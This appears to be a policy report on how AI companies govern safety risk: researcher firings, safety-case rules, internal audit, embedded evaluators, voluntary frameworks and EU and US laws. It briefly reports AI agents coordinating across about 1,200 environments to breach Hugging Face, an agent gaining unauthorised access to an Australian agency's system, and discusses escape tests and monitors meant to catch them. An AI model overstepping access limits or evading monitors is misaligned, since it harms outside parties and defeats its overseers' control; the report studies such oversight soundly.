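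Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. The index scores companies out of 10 for stating that such agreements cannot prevent staff from reporting safety problems. Anthropic and Google score 9, OpenAI 7 and Meta 0.

### The October 2026 firings

On 1 September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times, describes what followed. Security staff asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had helped METR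 investigate the Hugging Face breach. A week later OpenAI fired all three in separate, simultaneous meetings. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

OpenAI said that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that it also had other reasons for the firings. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

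The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. They say that OpenAI gave each of them a different explanation:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He was the company's main technical contact with METR, so talking to it was his job.
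- Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, but says that OpenAI had authorised the conversation and that he had removed company secrets.
- Wang says that OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier. OpenAI later said that it had no problem with the access itself.

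Wiblin thinks the reasons were probably a pretext because they were so weak and varied. The three had also campaigned within the company for readable reasoning and more outside scrutiny, which gives some support to their suspicion that OpenAI wanted them gone. But a company investigating a leak has a legitimate reason to keep the details private, since describing what leaked could confirm it. Balesni said part of him hoped it was just a badly run investigation by tired and suspicious people. The public evidence does not show which account is right.

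Other staff may be discouraged either way. On 11 September Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. He lost his job less than three weeks later. He says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders, though this is his account of private conversations.

Suppose a researcher would lose $2 million in shares if OpenAI fired her. If she thinks speaking to an auditor carries a 1% risk of dismissal, the expected cost of speaking is $20,000. If the firings lead her to raise that estimate to 5%, the expected cost rises to $100,000, even though no written policy has changed.

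By Korbak's account, OpenAI also fell short of Reason's just culture, since he still doesn't know what he did wrong. He wants companies to set clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic made a start in October, when it agreed to give METR's staff access similar to that of employees and told its own staff to share information with them, except for some categories such as the design of its models.

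OpenAI could also have put its reasons for the firings in writing and asked someone independent to review the evidence. The researchers addressed their protest letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The committee could commission such a review without publishing any secrets.

### Better evidence of a company's culture

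Policies and safety frameworks mostly describe what a company values, or wants others to think it values. Former employees know more about how the company behaves, but those who speak out are not a representative sample. People who leave over safety are likely to be more worried than those who stay, and some join competitors. Current employees have shares and careers that give them reasons to be positive.

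The number of public critics is also a weak measure of a company's safety culture. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 technical staff. At one, 50 people think the culture is bad and one of them says so publicly. At the other, 300 people think so, but only one speaks out because the contracts are harsher. The companies have the same number of public critics, although discontent is six times as common at the second.

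A critic's claims deserve more weight if others can check them. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* reports Kokotajlo's 2024 estimate that only about 16 of some 30 staff working on the safety of very advanced AI remained at OpenAI. The company could have corrected that figure if it was wrong, but Platformer complained that the signatories of the 2024 letter offered few details. Robinson's claim about missing expertise is specific enough to check, and he is harder to dismiss as an ideologue because he does not appear to be motivated by fear of human extinction.

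Regularly reported figures on how a company handles problems would be better evidence than policies or resignations. The table lists four such figures that outsiders could ask for.

| Indicator | What it could show | How it could mislead | What companies publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses that staff report | Whether people notice problems and dare to report them | The number also falls when staff stop reporting | OpenAI and Anthropic describe some incidents, but neither appears to publish a regular count |
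| Time to resolve a concern | Whether managers act on reports | Managers can close a case without fixing anything | No company publishes figures |
| Launches delayed on safety grounds | Whether safety can outweigh a deadline | A company can describe a commercial delay as a safety measure | OpenAI and Anthropic announce individual delays, but apparently no complete record |
| Repeat incidents | Whether the company learns from failures | The company decides which incidents count as similar | Apparently no company; outsiders have to compare separate disclosures |

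All nine companies in the index score zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work, for example by tracking how long investigations take and how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation. The Future of Life Institute notes that other companies, including Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens, publish annual whistleblowing statistics.

Voluntary descriptions of incidents are a poor substitute for a count of them, because the company chooses what to include. Senator Blumenthal's office asked OpenAI in September why it had not disclosed that its agents may have used other websites to coordinate. Outside researchers had suggested that the company knew about one such case by June.

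The indicators are more informative together. Suppose one company reports 40 near misses in a year, 4 of which repeat an earlier fault, and another reports 10, 5 of which are repeats. The first company looks worse on a simple count, but it probably hears about more of its problems and fixes them more reliably.

Companies could also survey their staff anonymously. The institute suggests a standard of at least 70% of staff agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but it mentions no such survey in its entries on the nine companies. An outside body would have to run the survey and publish the result whatever it was, along with the response rate, because staff who fear retaliation may not trust a promise of anonymity.

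## Rules that AI companies set and check for themselves

If staff are afraid to raise concerns, a company needs safeguards that don't depend on anyone speaking up, such as binding internal rules that can stop an unsafe job. In 2026 OpenAI adopted such a rule for its own research. Any job that runs AI agents must have an approved safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the job is safe enough to run.

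### How OpenAI's safety-case rule developed

The rule began as a proposal on 28 September 2026, while OpenAI was still pausing its frontier training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

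Six weeks later, when it introduced Control Room, OpenAI began requiring an approved safety case before running any research job with agents, Raj reports. This rule covers more than the September proposal, since researchers also use agents to test models and process data. The wider scope matters because the July breach of Hugging Face began in a test.

If researchers have to register with a system before a model will answer them, they can't forget it the way they might forget a policy document. But software can check only that a case exists and that someone approved it, so a person has to judge whether the argument is sound and whether it fits the job. If one case can cover hundreds of jobs, a researcher in a hurry might link a risky job to a case written for a safer one.

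In a case for a typical job, OpenAI might argue that the agents can't harm anyone outside the company. This would rest on the claims that the agents can't reach the internet, that a monitor would notice if they did, and that staff would then stop them in time. OpenAI could offer evidence for each claim. For the first, it now continuously runs escape tests like those from its September pause. It also measures how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour, since a model is easier to catch cheating if it writes down its plan. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the monitoring system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.

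Such evidence can be weaker than it looks. If 100 escape attempts all fail, this shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of such attempts would succeed. If 1,200 agents, roughly the number in the July incident, each made one attempt, about 35 could still get out. The case therefore also needs an argument for why the true rate is much lower, for example that the computers have no internet connection.

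Someone then has to approve the case. The three senior people who approve training runs under OpenAI's September guidelines could hardly read a case for every research job. If they delegate approval to the team that wants to run the job, it provides little check on that team.

The rule will also need exceptions, for instance when investigators have to rerun a dangerous agent quickly to understand an incident. Whoever grants an exception should record their name, substitute another safeguard for the missing one and set a fixed expiry date. In July, OpenAI had an understandable reason to test its models without several of their usual safeguards, but it did not compensate with closer monitoring. A company should also count its exceptions, because if half of all jobs run under one, the written rule no longer describes how the company works.

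### The charge of "paper safety"

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name and the basic idea but little of the method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start designing the system, and they update it until the system goes out of service. AI researchers mostly wait until a model exists, then argue that tests have found nothing wrong with it. The safety case for an aircraft engine, by contrast, relies on the careful decisions its designers made throughout development, and tests of the finished engine are only one part of it.

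The criticism also undermines the usual reason for adopting safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), one of the papers Feakins and colleagues criticise, recommends them partly because nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries use them. If AI developers leave out the techniques those industries rely on, the industries' experience is no reason to expect the same results.

Feakins and colleagues criticise a published outline in which only test results support the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. They also criticise a paper that implies an organisation's culture matters to the safety case only for less capable systems. They suspect the opposite, because people understand the most capable systems least and so depend more on the organisation around them.

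They warn that a badly made safety case becomes "paper safety", a document that people write to confirm a decision they have already made. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the July breach, thinks that writing a safety case makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

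OpenAI's rule answers part of this criticism because it applies during research, long before release. But Feakins and colleagues also describe how dividing a system into parts hides the way those parts affect one another, and writing a separate safety case for each job could create this problem. In July, agents in about 1,200 separate environments found a way to communicate. Every job could have had a reasonable safety case without anyone assessing what the agents might do together.

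Feakins and colleagues show that AI safety cases differ from the older ones used in nuclear power and aviation. It is harder to show that the older ones prevent accidents, because nuclear plants and airlines adopted many other safeguards over the same decades. How much the safety cases contributed can't be determined from their safety records.

### The three lines

Many companies, especially in finance, divide the work of managing risk into "three lines". The first line is the staff whose work creates the risk and who manage it from day to day. The second line is the specialists who set standards for them, advise them and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else is doing their job and reports directly to the board. Jonas Schuett, who studies how AI companies govern risk, has suggested ways for them to adopt this model. For OpenAI's safety-case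 rule, the division might look like this:

| Line | Who belongs to it | What they do about safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research and product teams | Write the case, keep the job within its limits and revise the case when the job changes |
| Second | Safety, security and compliance staff | Set the standard for a good case, challenge the evidence, and approve or refuse the job |
| Third | Internal auditors | Check a sample of jobs against their cases, review exceptions and tell the board what they find |

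AI companies already have people in the first two lines. They need the third, the auditors, because safety staff often build the safeguards, and a team that built a monitor is badly placed to judge whether it works. The second line also usually answers to the same executives as the first. If those executives overrule it too often, it can't easily tell the board without bypassing them, but the auditors can because reporting to the board is their job.

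Auditors can find a common fault by checking a random sample of jobs. If 5% of jobs don't match their safety cases, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one job in 1,000 has the fault, the chance falls to about 6%. Auditors can therefore use samples to tell a board whether staff usually follow a rule, but a search for rare misbehaviour by models has to cover every job.

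### Designing an internal audit

Internal audit dates from the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies, finance and the public sector. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) follow Schuett in recommending it for AI developers. Their paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, works through four decisions a developer would have to make.

The developer first decides what to audit. An audit of the model itself, such as its dangerous abilities or its filters, examines the source of the danger most directly. But it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways round the safeguards. An audit of the surrounding systems covers access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. These change more slowly, and ordinary security auditors already have many of the skills needed. An audit of governance examines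 who may release a model and how warnings reach them. It is the cheapest of the three and stays valid longest, but it doesn't test any technology.

OpenAI's rule needs all three kinds of audit. Governance auditors would check that the right people had approved each case, and model auditors would repeat some of the tests the case relies on. Systems auditors would try to run an unregistered job to see whether Control Room refused it. A systems audit might have prevented much of the delay in stopping the training run on 20 September.

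The second decision is who does the work. A company can more easily trust its own staff with secrets, but outsiders are more independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in using both, with an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access.

The developer also decides how often to audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. With annual audits, a fault that appears just after one audit could affect three releases before the next. They therefore suggest auditing different things at different intervals.

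The developer decides what the auditors may see. Auditors learn little from organisation charts and written policies. They learn much more from incident records, interviews, logs and code, but a leak of this material would do more damage. To reduce that risk, auditors could study the most sensitive material in a secure room or for a limited time.

The main benefit is that the board would get information that management has not filtered. External tests currently cover particular abilities of particular models, and Gomez and colleagues note that these tests largely leave out internal use of unreleased models. They also find little evidence that anyone checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework.

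Schuett warns that internal audit can slow releases and requires rare expertise, and that auditors may struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders. At Meta, for example, the auditors would report to a board that Mark Zuckerberg controls. Gomez and colleagues also reason from auditing standards and the experience of other industries, so their paper offers design options rather than evidence that internal audit makes AI safer.

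### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Until then, developers had kept tighter control. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

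A pilot at OpenAI that summer went further. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted the researchers on site and gave them devices they could not take off the premises. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. The two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the public version.

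Anthropic announced its own arrangement with the outside evaluator METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

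Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its inspectors or send them away. An evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to publish a finding that could make it lose that access, even if the company has no formal veto.

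OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table shows what each will do.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run; the scope of a broader study of monitors is not yet settled |
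| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

These projects could still find something important. Apollo, for example, will examine whether training rewarded models for undermining their developer's control, with access to training data and unreleased models. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

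However, the assessors' access is well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

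None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This is the most serious omission for internal regulation. In Gomez and colleagues' terms, the assessments are mostly audits of models and safeguards, with little on governance. By contrast, METR's agreement with Anthropic covers the company's practices and incidents.

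OpenAI presented its programme as support for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and the three safety researchers it fired in October see this as a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in his last week at the company, outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access that the pledge should already have settled. Companies may soon have less to negotiate, because Illinois will require large developers to commission independent compliance audits from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

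### What the published frameworks commit companies to

An auditor can check compliance with a rule only if the rule is specific. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

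The study also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies for each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with every company's best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 20% | 75% |
| Measures to reduce risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance has the most room for improvement. It covers decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. Companies can copy much of this from other industries without waiting for new science, but few had done so. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and only three other companies scored above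 zero.

SaferAI also found that, in most of the frameworks, the company "may consider" important steps, such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". An auditor could do little with this wording, because a company that has promised only to consider a pause can comply without pausing.

These scores are based only on published text, so a company could score well while ignoring its framework, or score badly because it takes great care but writes little down. This is a particular problem for risk culture, since a document can only describe the culture its writers want. The criteria also give credit for a commitment regardless of its quality. They come from a model of risk management that SaferAI's staff helped to develop, and a different benchmark could produce different scores. Anthropic's first place is better supported, because it also came first in the Future of Life Institute's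 *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which used broader evidence and ranked the company first in five of its six areas.

### Why self-imposed rules give way

SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Since then, the two highest-profile frameworks have both come under revision.

In its earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not make its models adequately safe. It dropped this pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, arguing that limits on one company make little sense if its rivals keep developing their models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

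Simple arithmetic shows what this argument needs in order to succeed. Suppose that a careful developer's next model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's has a 3% chance, independently of each other. If both go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 0.049, or 4.9%.

If the careful developer pauses and the rival carries on as before, the chance falls from 4.9% to 3%. The pause backfires only if it raises the rival's risk above 4.9%, for example because the rival gains the customers and money to build something more dangerous, or because the careful developer loses its influence over the industry's standards and the law. Both are possible, but a developer has to argue for them rather than just point out that others will continue. The developer also has to improve its safeguards during the pause, or it will only have postponed the risk.

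Every company can make the same argument about its competitors. Five developers might each be willing to pause if the other four did, yet none would pause. SaferAI similarly warns that frameworks measuring a model's risk relative to what competitors have released could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal. The company had already narrowed the framework once. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits it to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI moved persuasion, such as the use of models in political campaigns, to other company policies. It had a reasonable case for concentrating on the worst dangers, but the change means the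 framework's thresholds and required safeguards no longer cover persuasion.

Companies have good reasons to revise their rules. In 2023 nobody had seen a thousand agents organise an attack on another company, and a rule written then may require a useless safeguard while missing a serious danger. Staff who must follow an obsolete rule may also start to ignore the others. Some of OpenAI's changes since August make its practice stricter, including closer monitoring and the ban on live internet access during training. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn AI safety cases into fixed standards, because a safety case should change as engineers learn more.

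On the other hand, a company needs a rule most when following it is expensive. Suppose a rule costs nothing at nine launches out of ten, but following it at the tenth, the only dangerous one, would cause a delay costing $1 billion. A company that waives the rule for that launch has followed it 90% of the time and prevented no harm. Developers write their rules when the cost is still hypothetical, but apply them when a finished model is waiting for release. The executives who would lose money from a delay can usually change the rule.

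Anthropic's training delay in November shows that a company can still slow down when no rule requires it. But staff, rivals and regulators can't count on the next delay as they could if a rule required it, because it depends on what Amodei thinks at the time.

Outsiders can learn from when a company revises a rule and whether it makes the rule stricter or looser. A change made before anyone has tested the next model is more likely to reflect new knowledge than one made after the model has crossed a threshold. If new knowledge were equally likely to favour stricter and looser rules, the chance of five revisions in a row all loosening them would be only about 3%. Five such revisions would not prove bad faith, since the early rules may have been too cautious, but the company should have to explain them.

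### Making retreat more expensive

A company that cares only about money will keep its rule if abandoning it costs more than following it. At present, abandoning a rule costs little. SaferAI notes that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in that much in about 26 minutes. It may also be able to avoid the fine by amending the framework before doing what the old version forbade, so the procedure for amendments matters more than the size of the fine.

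A waiting period would prevent managers from relaxing a threshold to release a model that has just crossed it. A developer could commit to letting any looser rule take effect only after 90 days, and never for a model already in training. Stricter rules could take effect at once. Because 90 days is a long time to keep a rule that turns out to be harmful, the policy would also need a way to loosen rules faster in an emergency, ideally with the consent of someone outside management.

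SaferAI recommends that companies publish every change to their rules, with the reasons for it. This is easier to do and would help outsiders tell whether a company has learned something or is backing away from a commitment. It would work better if embedded evaluators or internal auditors also reported whether the company had complied with the old rule up to the day it changed. A company could go further and promise its customers or staff compensation if it breaks a specific commitment, which would give someone outside management a reason to enforce it.

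Software can also make it harder for a company to back out of its own rules. Once Control Room rejects jobs that lack a safety case, a manager who wants to ignore the rule has to get someone to change the system, which leaves a record and is harder than privately asking a researcher to skip the safety case. The company's leaders could still order the change.

None of these measures removes the fear of losing to a less careful rival. A conditional pledge might reduce it. Each developer would promise to pause at a given threshold if named competitors made the same promise and let outsiders verify it. No company would then have to stop alone, but a single important developer that refused to join could release all the others from their promises.

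## Laws that require AI companies to manage risk

AI companies can't rewrite safety laws when compliance becomes expensive, as they can with their own safety rules. Frontier developers have had legal duties to manage catastrophic risks in the European Union since 2025 and in California since 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. All of these laws leave most of the details to the developer, so their effect depends on who checks the developer's work and what happens if it is poor.

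### Rules about measures, results and management

A law can require a specific measure, such as a guard on a machine. It can set a target, such as a limit on a factory's emissions, and let each firm decide how to meet it. Or it can require firms to study their own risks, plan how to control them and document what they do. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call this last approach management-based regulation.

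Lawmakers have tried all three for AI:

- The proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act prescribes a measure. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
- New York's legislature tried to set a result in 2025. It passed a version of the RAISE Act that forbade developers to release a model if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped the ban.
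- California's SB 53 is management-based. Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but the law sets no limit on the risk itself.

The best type of regulation depends on how much firms differ and how easily a regulator can measure the harm they cause. If firms are similar and the regulator knows what works, it can require specific precautions. If it can measure the harm, it can set a limit on it, even when firms differ widely. Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation suits cases where firms differ and harm is hard to measure, because each firm knows its own operations better than an inspector does.

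Food safety is one example. An inspector can't see bacteria on a fish fillet, and a cannery has different hazards from a smokehouse. American seafood processors therefore have to list the hazards in their own production and identify the steps where they can control each one. They set a limit for each step, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and decide in advance what staff will do if a batch fails to meet it.

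Frontier AI fits these conditions well. Developers build different models with different safeguards, nobody can directly measure the chance of a catastrophe, and developers keep much of the evidence internal. However, thousands of companies process food, while only about a dozen have frontier safety frameworks. A well-staffed AI regulator could study each of these developers closely and rely less on the companies' own plans. Some measures, such as keeping logs of what agents do, are also useful at almost any AI company, so a law can prescribe these and leave the rest to the developer.

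### Whether planning laws reduce harm

The best evidence comes from laws on toxic chemicals. Fourteen American states adopted laws requiring manufacturers to review their use of these chemicals and set goals for reducing the risk. Massachusetts, for example, required factories to make a plan but not to carry it out. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared about 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without these laws. Plants subject to the laws reduced their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others, although the difference faded after about six years.

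This design is better than a before-and-after comparison, because plants in the other states show what might have happened without a law. But states chose whether to adopt a law, and those that did may have differed in other ways. The effect probably faded because planning helped managers find cheap improvements they had overlooked, and these eventually ran out.

The figures come from the plants' own reports to a federal register, so a plant could look cleaner by changing how it counts. A second study of such programmes, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, also found strong evidence that they affected toxic releases. According to the study, closer monitoring by regulators could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

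The evidence on food is less clear. In 1998 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring hazard plans at the largest meat and poultry plants. It found salmonella on about 11% of chickens in the first year, compared with about 20% before the rule. But the rule also set limits on salmonella, and the department had no comparison group, so the improvement could have come from the plans, the limits or something else.

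Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, found relatively few empirical studies of laws that require companies to manage their own risks. The available studies concern harms that occur often enough to count. A regulator can measure the chemicals a factory releases each year to see whether the factory's plan is working, but has no comparable measure of the risk that an AI model will help someone make a biological weapon.

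### Paperwork, audits and penalties

Critics object that firms will respond to a planning law by producing documents instead of real safeguards. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $50 million a year, while a plausible document describing one costs $1 million. A company that cares only about money will just write the document unless the expected penalty exceeds the $49 million it saves.

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not change that decision even if the state caught the company every time. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is $600 million, so the fine deters if the chance of getting caught exceeds

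49 ÷ 600 = 8.2%.

Audits and penalties therefore work together, because an audit makes it more likely that someone finds the empty document, and a penalty means the company faces consequences when they do. The company also risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation, so the fine isn't its only reason to comply.

Experiments support this reply to the critics. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared California workplaces that the state had randomly chosen to inspect with similar ones that it had not inspected. Inspected workplaces afterwards had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs.

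Who pays the auditor also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system at randomly chosen plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

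Auditors in Gujarat misreported chimney emissions even though someone else could check the figures, which is a warning for AI auditing. Most questions an AI auditor faces can't be settled by such a measurement, and an auditor who has to judge whether a safety case is convincing has more room to please the client.

Large penalties also give managers a reason not to look for incidents if the company is fined for each one it reports. A law can reduce this problem by punishing late or false reports much more heavily than the incidents themselves.

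### Four legal regimes

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them, and its safety and security chapter covers catastrophic risks. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to these developers whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

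| | EU code, safety and security chapter | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | AI Act duties since 2 August 2025; EU powers to enforce them since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Audit duty starts in 2028 |
| Incident reporting | To the EU's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days of learning that the model was involved, depending on the harm | To the state's emergency office, within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | To the state, within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred | Developers must report incidents |
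| Allocation of responsibility | Developer assigns oversight, management, monitoring and assurance of risks, and provides the resources | Published framework describes internal governance | Much as in California | Published safety plan |
| Risk culture | Developer must promote a healthy one | No direct duty, but protection for whistleblowers | No direct duty | No direct duty known |
| Audit | Outside evaluators must usually test the model | None | None | Independent compliance audits |
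| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Civil penalties |

The EU code has the most detailed requirements for how a company organises itself. It is the only one of the four that clearly addresses risk culture, though an official would find it hard to prove that a company's culture was unhealthy. Illinois has the strongest audit requirement. Its outside auditors will check whether a company complies with its obligations, whereas outside evaluators under the EU code examine a model's risks. The Illinois requirement in effect extends internal audit, the third line of risk management, to people outside the company.

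California considered a similar requirement. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 Analysis* (2025) describes how legislators narrowed the bill in response to opposition. They removed a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. In December 2025 it became the first major developer to publish its compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). If the law mostly requires what companies were already doing, it will prevent little harm at first. It will matter more if a company wants to abandon those practices, though a developer can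 still weaken its framework by amending it openly.

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined a frontier developer under any of these four regimes. New York's law was not yet in force, and the EU had been able to enforce its rules on these models for only four months. California had been able to enforce its law for eleven months, during which Hugging Face was breached.

Eight states are also suing OpenAI, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. They want a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards. Such an order could do more than a fine, because it would stop the testing.

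### The Australian breach as a test of reporting rules

On 18 June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government agency's system. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Whether such a delay breaks a reporting rule depends on when the reporting period begins.

The table applies three deadlines to the dates: 72 hours in New York, five days under the EU code for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 days in California for most incidents. Since the discovery could fall on any day in August, the last two columns show the earliest and latest possible dates.

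| Deadline | Clock starts at access, 18 June | Clock starts at discovery, if 1 August | Clock starts at discovery, if 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 81 days late | 37 days late | 7 days late |
| 5 days | 79 days late | 35 days late | 5 days late |
| 15 days | 69 days late | 25 days late | 5 days early |

A notice on 10 September would therefore miss both a 72-hour and a five-day deadline from discovery, no matter which day in August OpenAI made the discovery. It would meet a 15-day deadline only if OpenAI made the discovery on or after 26 August.

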